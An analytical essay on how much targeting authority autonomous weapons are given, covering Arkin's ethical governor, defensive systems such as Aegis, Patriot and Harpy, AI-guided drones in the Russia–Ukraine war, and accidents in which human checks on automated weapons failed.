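A check can also return no result because a sensor or communication link has failed. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does then. Lost communication is the most important case because an enemy can cause it on purpose.

| Default | Reason for it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and wait | No unsupervised mistakes, and contact may come back | An enemy with a jammer can disarm the weapon |
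| Return | Removes the weapon from the area and saves it for later | Needs fuel and navigation, which the enemy may also have disrupted |
| Self-deactivate or self-destruct | Ends the danger and keeps the weapon out of enemy hands | Wastes the weapon, and wreckage or an explosion may hurt people below |
| Continue against an approved target | A person has already chosen the target, and jamming does not protect it | Nobody can cancel if the target or its surroundings change |

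The case for continuing an attack after contact is lost is strongest when little time is left and the target cannot change much. A missile five seconds from a radar station is about to do what its operator decided. The case is weaker for a munition that has followed a lorry for 20 minutes without contact, because the lorry may now be parked in a market. The law requires attackers to call off a strike once it is clear that they have the wrong kind of target or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. Without a link, they may learn this but be unable to stop the weapon.

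The US Department of Defense's pre-2023 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging a target after losing contact, unless an authorised operator had already selected it. The weapons could therefore still attack targets chosen before contact was lost.

The current directive requires a weapon to break off or get further input if it cannot finish within its limits. Deveraux reads this strictly, to mean that a weapon that gets no new guidance must destroy itself or return to base, not just hold fire. He thinks the restriction burdens units that expect poor communications, which he elsewhere lists among the circumstances that might justify using an autonomous weapon.

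Loss of contact with a human supervisor can be a reason to withdraw the machine's authority or to grant it, depending largely on whether the planners expected it. Planners who assumed from the start that there would be no contact could choose a remote area, a distinctive target and a short mission. If they counted on a supervisor and then lost the link, the attack has lost a safeguard that nothing has replaced, so holding fire or withdrawing is the more sensible default. A gun that protects a crewed ship is an exception, because the crew may die if it holds fire.

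### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed putting the conditions in a separate layer of software that could block the weapon's actions. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. He took the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM, which reported that it was unclear whether or when the Pentagon would use the system.

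The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It works in four steps.

1. It gathers statements about the situation from sensors, maps and mission orders, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "a medical facility is nearby".
2. It checks that the machine has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It checks that the attack would break no prohibition, and that at least one rule of engagement for the mission requires the attack.
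4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the option that does least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that option does too much harm for a target of that importance.

If a check fails, the weapon does not fire, and the governor reports which constraint prevented it. Prohibitions drawn from the law of war stay in permanent storage, and changing them requires two-key permission.

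Arkin and his students tested the governor in simulation, using invented figures for the weapons. In one test, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point from which a guided bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

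The machine classified the danger to the taxi as acceptable using Arkin's table, which matches five grades of military necessity with four grades of collateral damage. Boulanin and colleagues argue that proportionality does not work like this, because civilian harm and military advantage are both hard to quantify and nobody can fix the relation between them in numbers. They argue that a person therefore has to weigh the two in each case. A person did weigh them for Arkin's table, but in advance, without considering the particular case of the taxi.

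A more basic problem is that the governor depends on the perception it is supposed to check. In both simulations, the aircraft had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin openly assumed that machines would become able to do this, and Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a review of his 2009 book of the same name, notes that he assumes hypothetically that all the other necessary technologies exist. If the recogniser labels a school bus as a troop carrier with high certainty, the governor correctly applies its rules to false information. More rules would not help unless some of them used other information.

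A surveyed map of hospitals provides information that does not depend on the camera. The governor is therefore more believable for keeping bombs off known buildings than for establishing who is in a vehicle.

The wording of a constraint also affects which attacks it stops. Arkin's prohibition on attacking near cultural property applies when the system has evidence of a landmark close to the target. If a cemetery is missing from the map and the system does not recognise it on camera, the prohibition would presumably not apply. A requirement to confirm that the area is clear would stop that attack, but it would also stop many lawful ones, because such confirmation is often unavailable.

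### Conditions on people and units

Armed forces can also set conditions for the people who use the weapon. Deveraux proposes four headings for American policy: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Like other critics of the human-in-the-loop idea, he thinks people control a weapon mainly through design and planning. He thinks the existing directive covers how to get a weapon approved but gives little guidance on how to use it.

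Operators would be certified through classroom work and simulated missions, as the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes already are. The level of command that holds authority would depend on the weapon. A division or a joint task force might control systems that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. Most restrictions would come from a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may go without human contact. For accountability, units would report and investigate unintended engagements, perhaps through a database like the one the American military keeps for aviation accidents.

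He applies the scheme to a swarm of small drones that protects ground troops by flying into enemy aircraft. A certified operator accompanies the unit and watches the swarm on a tablet. The commander's orders say when it may be active, higher headquarters limit where it may fly, and planners allow for friendly aircraft. If the unit comes under attack, the commander may let the operator stop supervising and fight. Troops in danger of being overrun clearly need the help, but this removes supervision just when friendly helicopters are most likely to arrive.

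Deveraux also wants policy to affirm that a lawful plan by a trained staff satisfies the directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement. Boulanin and colleagues would accept this only in the most static and predictable settings. Elsewhere, they want someone to be able to intervene during the attack. Their position is more convincing wherever civilians come and go, because training and planning cannot establish in advance who will be there.

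Accountability depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Deveraux concedes that many strikes in a large coordinated attack would probably go unobserved, and that a minefield of airborne munitions could attack without anyone knowing. He suggests using surveillance to check afterwards. If nobody looks, or the wreckage is ambiguous, nobody will report or investigate the mistake.

Staffing is another limit. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, human–robot interaction researchers cited by Boulanin and colleagues, proposed a formula for how many people it takes to run a group of robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people, and a swarm of 50 such drones would need 101. Few armies would want a swarm that needed so many people, since saving manpower is a large part of its appeal.

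There is some evidence that institutions struggle to maintain such conditions. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage it. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, an army can't count on monitoring as a safeguard if the people building the system don't know whether it will happen. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project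 Agincourt* reports that the US Army is expanding its career fields for uncrewed systems. This expansion may eventually supply more qualified operators.

### An attack that meets every condition

Suppose an army sends a munition to attack military lorries on a 6 km stretch of road between 10 and 11 pm. The villagers have left, and soldiers have closed the road to civilian traffic. The weapon may attack at most twice, needs a confidence score of at least 0.90 to do so, and must return if it loses contact. A certified operator is supervising, and the right commander has signed the order.

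At 10.40, an enemy army ambulance turns onto the road to collect wounded soldiers. It has the same chassis as the lorries, and the red cross on its roof does not show up in the munition's heat image. The recogniser classifies it as a military lorry with a score of 0.94. The ambulance is inside the area and within the hour. The law protects army medics and their vehicle, but medics are not civilians, so no civilians are present. The sensors and the link are working, and the munition has not attacked anything yet. The operator sees a warm lorry shape on the screen, has no reason to object, and lets the attack go ahead.

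Whether the commander broke the law depends on what precautions were feasible, but the attack was a false engagement either way. A smaller area or a shorter period might have prevented it, but only by luck. A threshold of 0.95 would have saved this ambulance, but another might score 0.96. A rule against attacking medical vehicles would not have helped, because the recogniser had classified the ambulance as a lorry. The operator could have called off the attack if the ambulance's headquarters had announced the evacuation over an open radio channel and somebody had heard the message and passed it on.

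## How is authority set in weapons already in use?

Armed forces already use weapons at nearly every grade of authority. Crews can change the grade of some weapons with a switch, while the grade of others is fixed. For a few weapons, outsiders are not certain of the grade.

| Weapon and mode | Who decides to attack the individual target | Main conditions | Can a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
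| Phalanx, manual | Operator, on the computer's recommendation | Short range, fast approach | Yes, by withholding fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Computer | Short range, fast approach | Yes, if there is time |
| Aegis, lower modes | Operator | The captain's orders | Yes, by withholding fire |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Computer | Rules the crew has entered, such as speed and height | Yes, if there is time |
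| Patriot, semi-automatic | Operator | Type of threat, area defended | Yes, by withholding fire |
| Patriot, automatic | Computer | Type of threat, area defended | Yes, if there is time |
| Harpy | Munition | Matching radar signal, search area, flight time | Apparently not, though its maker has claimed otherwise |
| SGR-A1 | Disputed | Closed border zone, no valid access code | Yes, on published descriptions |
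| Drone with target lock | Operator | The marked object, the last part of the flight | Only while the link works |
| Drone that picks its own target | Software | Programmed location, learned category of object | Not without a link |

### Weapons that defend a position

The Phalanx gives its crew the simplest choice, between manual and automatic fire. Its hardware sets most of the conditions for firing, since it has a short range and reacts to objects that approach fast.

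Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, connects a ship's radar and computers to its missiles and allows finer control. In the lower modes, the computer works out how to intercept a target, but a person must order the launch. In the highest mode, Auto-Special, the system fires at any object that meets a rule the crew has entered, unless somebody stops it. A rule can set limits on speed, height and direction, so the crew can allow automatic fire at low, supersonic objects coming from one side and keep every other decision for themselves.

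The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system that defends bases and cities, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator intervenes. Choosing between them is harder than for a ship on the open sea because friendly aircraft often share the sky a Patriot battery defends, and Patriots shot down two of them in the 2003 Iraq war. Automatic fire is easier to justify against a ballistic missile, which has nobody inside and falls along a steep path that few aircraft could follow.

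Designers let these systems fire automatically because the attacker often knows where the ship or base is, can choose when to strike, and can send many missiles that arrive within seconds of each other, so the defenders can't wait for a better view. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, cites Horowitz and Scharre's count of at least 30 countries that have supervised defensive weapons for attacks that may be too fast for people to respond to.

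A weapon that defends a position also has two advantages over one that flies away to search for targets. It can identify threats more easily, because an object heading for the ship is more likely to be hostile than the same object flying past. Its crew knows roughly what else is nearby, and can switch the weapon off when a ferry or an airliner comes into range.

Saxon wants designers to slow autonomous weapons enough for people to apply reasoning and law while the weapons operate. This would be self-defeating for a ship's last defence, which must react fast enough to stop an incoming missile. The proposal works better for weapons that spend hours searching for targets.

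### Harpy

The Israeli Harpy, already in use, searches an area for hostile radars. Saxon describes the decision to launch as the last human decision, which puts the Harpy at level 5 of Sharkey's scale, the level without human approval or veto. All the protection therefore has to come from conditions on the type of signal, the search area and the flight time.

Lack of time is a weaker justification for attacking without human approval with the Harpy than with the Phalanx, because the Harpy can circle for many hours. However, a radar crew may switch off its radar within seconds, so the signal could be gone if an operator takes a minute to approve an attack. An enemy could also jam the link that carries the approval. These are real military reasons, but they are usually less pressing than a ship's need to survive an incoming missile, because an army that misses a radar can often try again.

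The missing approval is easier to accept because the targets are air-defence radars. These are military by nature, so a correct match will usually be a lawful target. But the signal does not show who is nearby, and a radar may emit the same signal beside a block of flats as it would in a desert.

Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, has described the weapon's grade of authority in two incompatible ways. In 2015 it told Saxon, a legal researcher, that a person is in the loop whenever its weapons acquire a target, and that current systems have no loitering mode. Its promotional material said that the Harpy "operates autonomously" and loiters for many hours. The company might count the people who choose the search area and the radar types as being in the loop, but that doesn't explain why it denied that its systems loiter. It had a reason to emphasise human control to a legal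 researcher and autonomy to potential buyers.

### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. It has day and night cameras, a laser rangefinder and a mount for a machine gun. According to published descriptions, the system treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and demands a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give a valid code in time, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets and live fire. An operator can override the system.

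Sources disagree about whether the gun can choose live fire by itself. According to a 2008 report from California Polytechnic State University, either a soldier or the robot, in fully automatic mode, could fire the gun. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman said the robots watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The project is highly classified, and the number of guns in service is unknown.

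The case for automatic fire looks much weaker for this gun than on a ship, because people walk slowly. The gun can reportedly detect a person about 2 km away at night. At 1.5 metres per second, an intruder would need 22 minutes to reach it, which gives an operator plenty of time to look at the screen. South Korea's main motive was to replace soldiers on guard duty, and a gun that needs an operator's approval to fire can still replace most of them.

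Even in a closed border strip, one of the few places where an army might presume that everyone is hostile, the gun's human target may be trying to surrender. A North Korean soldier who crosses to defect will not know the access code any more than an attacker would, so in automatic mode the gun would need a reliable way to detect that he is surrendering.

### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

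The most common form of autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine leaves the choice of target to a person. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones lose contact before they reach their targets. Trench Art, a website that covers the war, reports that Ukraine's short-range drones received AI guidance on a large scale for the final approach in 2025, and that its longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

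Soldiers call the function "target lock" or "last-mile autonomy". UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* summarises an interview in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained its use. The attack goes roughly as follows.

1. The operator finds a target through the drone's camera.
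2. The operator marks it for the guidance software.
3. The software follows the marked object from one image to the next and corrects the drone's course.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues towards that object.

Links can also fail without jamming. Zhluktenko mentions the Hornet, a drone that communicates with its operator through a satellite terminal. Its antenna can lose the satellite when the drone dives steeply.

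An attack near the occupied village of Borysivka illustrates the arrangement. According to Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, Russian drone operators had moved into abandoned warehouses. After jamming stopped two ordinary Ukrainian drones, a Ukrainian operator sent a Bumblebee, a small drone from a company run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The operator selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took over. He lost contact during the approach, but the drone continued and hit the building. Nobody established whether it had hurt anyone inside.

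The Bumblebee was a semi-autonomous weapon in this attack because a person had selected the target. Once the link was lost, the operator could no longer cancel the attack, but the machine's grade of authority did not rise.

Software that picks a target does a different job from target-lock software. Suppose three lorries are standing in a row, and an operator marks the middle one before the link fails. Target-lock software has to find that same lorry in each new image, and in principle it can do so without classifying it as a lorry. Software that picks targets has to find anything in a learned category, so it might attack any of the three, or a similar lorry in the next village.

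The two jobs begin to overlap when the drone loses sight of its target. Experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe "automatic target reacquisition", in which software finds a target again after an interruption. If smoke hides the middle lorry for one second, the lorry that reappears is almost certainly the right one. After half a minute, it could be another vehicle of the same type, in which case the drone would attack something nobody had chosen. Limiting the drone to a short search for a lost target would keep most attacks semi-autonomous.

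Target lock still needs a working link until the operator has seen and marked the target, so jamming before then defeats the attack. This limitation explains some of the interest in drones that choose their own targets, which need no link. These drones also send out no signal that could reveal where the operator is, and Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets.

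### Descriptions that hide who chooses

Short official descriptions often do not distinguish between following a target and selecting one. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the guidance system of the LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, "identifies the target" and guides the drone to impact by itself, which suggests that the drone selects its own target. According to a more detailed account in the Ukrainian press, the operator confirms the target by eye and presses an "Intercept" button, and can still detonate the drone remotely afterwards.

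The ministry's account of its long-range drones is also ambiguous. The drones find their way without satellite navigation by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Near the end of the flight, the software analyses live video to identify military equipment. The software only confirms the target if planners have already chosen a particular radar, but it selects the targets itself if they have chosen an airfield and left the rest to the drone.

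The opposite mistake is to describe a choice by software as human control. One expert interviewed by UNN does not expect operators to disappear soon, because somebody still has to guide the drone to the right area before it "begins searching for and identifying" the target by itself. A drone that then attacks whatever it finds is an autonomous weapon, even if an operator guided it there. The expert also warned that an error during a 200 km flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

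### How often do these drones hit?

Most published performance figures come from organisations that sell or promote the technology. For example, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 target-lock module costs from $150 and raises hit rates two to five times.

That range means little without the starting hit rate. A unit that already hits with 30% of its drones cannot improve fivefold, since that would be 150%, and a unit that improves fivefold from 5% to 25% still misses three times out of four. Such figures also count a strike as a success if the drone reaches the object the operator marked, even if that object was a bus marked by mistake.

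Ukraine's defence ministry, which wants armies and donors to back its drone programme, announced in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That rise could have come from flying ten times as many of these drones, with no change in accuracy. The ministry's tests that month give a better idea of what it expects of them. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At 25 metres per second, a drone takes 20 seconds to fly 500 m, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the vehicle.

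The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the technology. This is a weaker commitment than promising that a human chooses every target.

The Bumblebee's maker reported more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, which shows that Ukraine used the drone widely but not how often it hit its targets. A Russian technical report on a damaged Bumblebee is probably better evidence of quality, since Russian specialists had no reason to advertise the drone. Haqqin.az's *Роботы выходят на войну* recounts that the specialists found the flaws of a prototype but concluded that the technology would prove effective and spread.

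### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone said to have picked its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One hit the wall of a nearby block of flats and exploded close to people sheltering there. Three of them died: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Early reports gave lower death tolls, probably because some victims died later of their injuries.

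Kramer's investigation for The New York Times concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that its software then chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Many news outlets and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, have repeated this, but their reports rest largely on the same investigation and so add little independent support. Senior UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment on the case when journalists asked in August, according to Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*.

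The evidence comes from several kinds of source.

- **Reporters** saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, in each. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.
- **The manufacturer**, Nvidia, confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product. It said that it does not sell them in Russia but that resellers do offer them widely. A photograph cannot show what software a computer was running.
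- **Ukrainian officials and investigators** reported that the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and that none of them was transmitting. They also said that the computer was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code that listed what the drone had learned to attack.
- **An outside expert**, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

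The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones at the end of their flight. They are weaker evidence that software picked the target, because a drone without a radio link can also fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. The computer does not settle the question either, since the drones needed one to navigate by terrain images. The stronger evidence for selection by software is the list of target types, which the public knows about through officials of a country at war with Russia. Their account is detailed and fits the hardware, so it is probably right, but outsiders cannot check the list, which is its most important part.

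Even if every detail is correct, the drone may not have been an autonomous weapon in the American sense. Its operators had chosen a petrol station. If the software could attack only objects at that station, the operators had arguably selected a specific target group, and the software merely chose the point of impact. If it would have attacked a propane tank anywhere along its route, the software was selecting the target. Hindustan Times takes the second view, writing that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Kramer's account of a drone programmed for one station is compatible with either view.

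The deaths are also poor evidence about how reliably trained recognisers identify targets. The drone killed people because it failed to get round a building, a navigation failure, and nothing in the published account suggests that the software mistook a person for a tank. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

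### Other reports of drones choosing targets

Ukraine has described several other Russian weapons in similar terms. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analyses of a captured V2U drone, which had no parts for communicating with an operator but had enough computing power to run recognition software. Observers also reported that V2U drones selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Together, these findings are better evidence of autonomous targeting than an onboard computer alone, but they all come from the Ukrainian side.

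The evidence for other models is weaker. Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian general, called a new version of the Shahed attack drone a "digital predator" that strikes without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine's military intelligence service found the same type of computer in a Russian S-71M cruise missile, with markings that date it to March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In both cases, the computer could have been used to navigate or to follow a chosen target, rather than to select one. Conflict Armament Research, a private organisation that examines captured weapons, has also found AI-assisted systems in downed Russian drones. Its work is more independent than either army's claims,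 but "AI-assisted" can mean anything from navigation to target selection.

Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that autonomous drones had hit fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, according to Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*. Fedorov has a stake in the matter, since he argued while in office that only autonomous weapons could guarantee security and compared them to nuclear weapons, according to Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that no civilians died, because Russia controls the territory.

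The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian software company, makes the narrower claim that its software lets drones search for static targets, such as oil tanks, and hit them without human control. This is fairly plausible, because a large oil tank is easier to recognise than a vehicle and cannot move into a crowd, but the claim comes from someone who sells the software.

Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, Operation Spiderweb, is harder to classify. Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but it is unclear from this description whether they had also chosen each aircraft.

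People who work with Ukrainian drones generally describe less autonomy. Zhluktenko says that all currently deployed systems keep a human in the loop to a significant degree. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. A programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the present stage "task-level autonomy", while a colleague thinks that both sides can already go further but rarely do. These statements are compatible with Fedorov's if the Crimea strikes were trials and not yet normal practice.

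Outside this war, public claims about new drones are mostly about how they fly. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, which supposedly replan their own routes when jammed. Nobody has independently verified this. The US Air Force describes its new uncrewed jets as semi-autonomous, and in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of them general instructions that its software carried out in flight. It is unclear from either account whether a person or a program would choose the targets.

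### What evidence can show about a single strike

Knowing a weapon's model is not enough to establish who or what chose the target in a given attack, because a drone that follows a human's choice in one attack may make its own in another. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee drone can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). One of the new American jets has switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight.

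| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or cable | Nobody could intervene late in the flight | Whether people chose the target before launch |
| Powerful computer on board | The drone could run a recogniser | Whether it ran one, and for what |
| Stored list of target types | The software could recognise those objects | Whether that function was active in this attack |
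| Video of the impact | What the drone hit | Who or what chose it |
| The weapon's logs and the operator's records | Often the mode, and when somebody marked a target | Whether anyone altered them |

The last row is the most useful, but the attacking force usually holds those records and has military reasons to keep them secret. Defensive systems have the same problem, since a missile fragment looks the same whether a Patriot crew ordered the launch or the computer did. A News notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

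Public reports could miss autonomous attacks or exaggerate their number. A drone with an antenna may have picked its own target after losing contact, and investigators who found the antenna might assume that a pilot chose the target. Officials may also call an enemy drone autonomous because it contained an AI computer that only helped it navigate. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were unusually lucky because some of the drones failed to explode and the computer was not encrypted, but Russia could encrypt the computers in future drones.

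## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

Every grade of authority that keeps a person involved in the attack rests on the assumption that the person will notice and stop the machine if it is about to attack the wrong target. To do this, the person needs some sign that the machine is wrong, enough time to look into it, and the nerve to overrule a system that is usually right. Accident inquiries and experiments give some idea of how often people succeed.

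### A Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

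The crew had evidence besides the symbol. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which automatically answers a coded radio query. The Patriot sent the query and got no answer. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer already used a missing IFF reply as one criterion for classifying an object as a hostile missile, so the missing reply gave the crew no independent reason to believe the classification. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not query a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air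 picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without direct links to its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

The inquiry also blamed decisions other people had made long before that night. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

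*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence. This seems fair to the crew, but it is not reassuring, because fully trained people followed their rules, had a minute to think, and still approved a mistaken engagement.

### An order that fired the missile

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

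Eleven days after the first accident, the new safeguard failed. A Patriot radar reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

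A person had to act before this weapon could fire, but the officer who gave the order either did not know or did not remember that it was the last human step. Hawley also blames the design, because the Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly jets were not a concern.

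In *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television report that relies partly on unnamed army sources, Riggs (2004) says the symbol looked more credible to the soldiers than earlier false tracks had. By this account, several batteries were tracking it, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on one battery's own position. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. If the same interference affected all the batteries' radars, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

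About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen also showed White's companion aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to the same sources, that battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time, looked closely at the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the screen of the battery involved in White's death showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, which were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with battalion and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

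If these accounts are right, human checks on the same equipment failed once and worked twice within about two days. One successful crew had extra time, and the other had a very recent reason to doubt the machine. The army could have warned every crew earlier. According to an internal army report cited by Riggs, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

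The official investigation found that two batteries had misidentified White's aircraft and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble.

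The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very poor at this sort of work, and that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In his experience, officials claimed there was human control even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

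### Right instruments, wrong people

In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack. But the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of "algorithm aversion", the habit of dismissing a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. In its account, the crew rejected a machine that had correctly identified an airliner. This probably makes the decision sound more deliberate than it was, because misreading an altitude is different from considering the machine's answer and rejecting it. Aegis supplied correct measurements, but the Navy's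 investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led operators to distort them without realising it.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, studied the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and two other cases. He argues that human error played a part, but that choices by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to how the software added to the risk. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the screen showed the correct altitude, but operators had to compare successive readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing, which is hard for a frightened person to do.

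In a smaller accident in the 1991 Gulf War, a ship's gun finished its first burst before anyone could have stopped it. An Iraqi missile was heading for a group of warships, and the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. By the usual account, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

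### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents are a biased sample because investigators rarely examine cases where the crew corrected the computer's mistake. Experimenters can count both the corrections and the failures.

Early studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, mostly concerned aviation. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, extended this work to military command, including decision aids for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer offers a solution, especially under time pressure. The F/A-18 case fits her description well, since pressing one button would have shown the target's speed.

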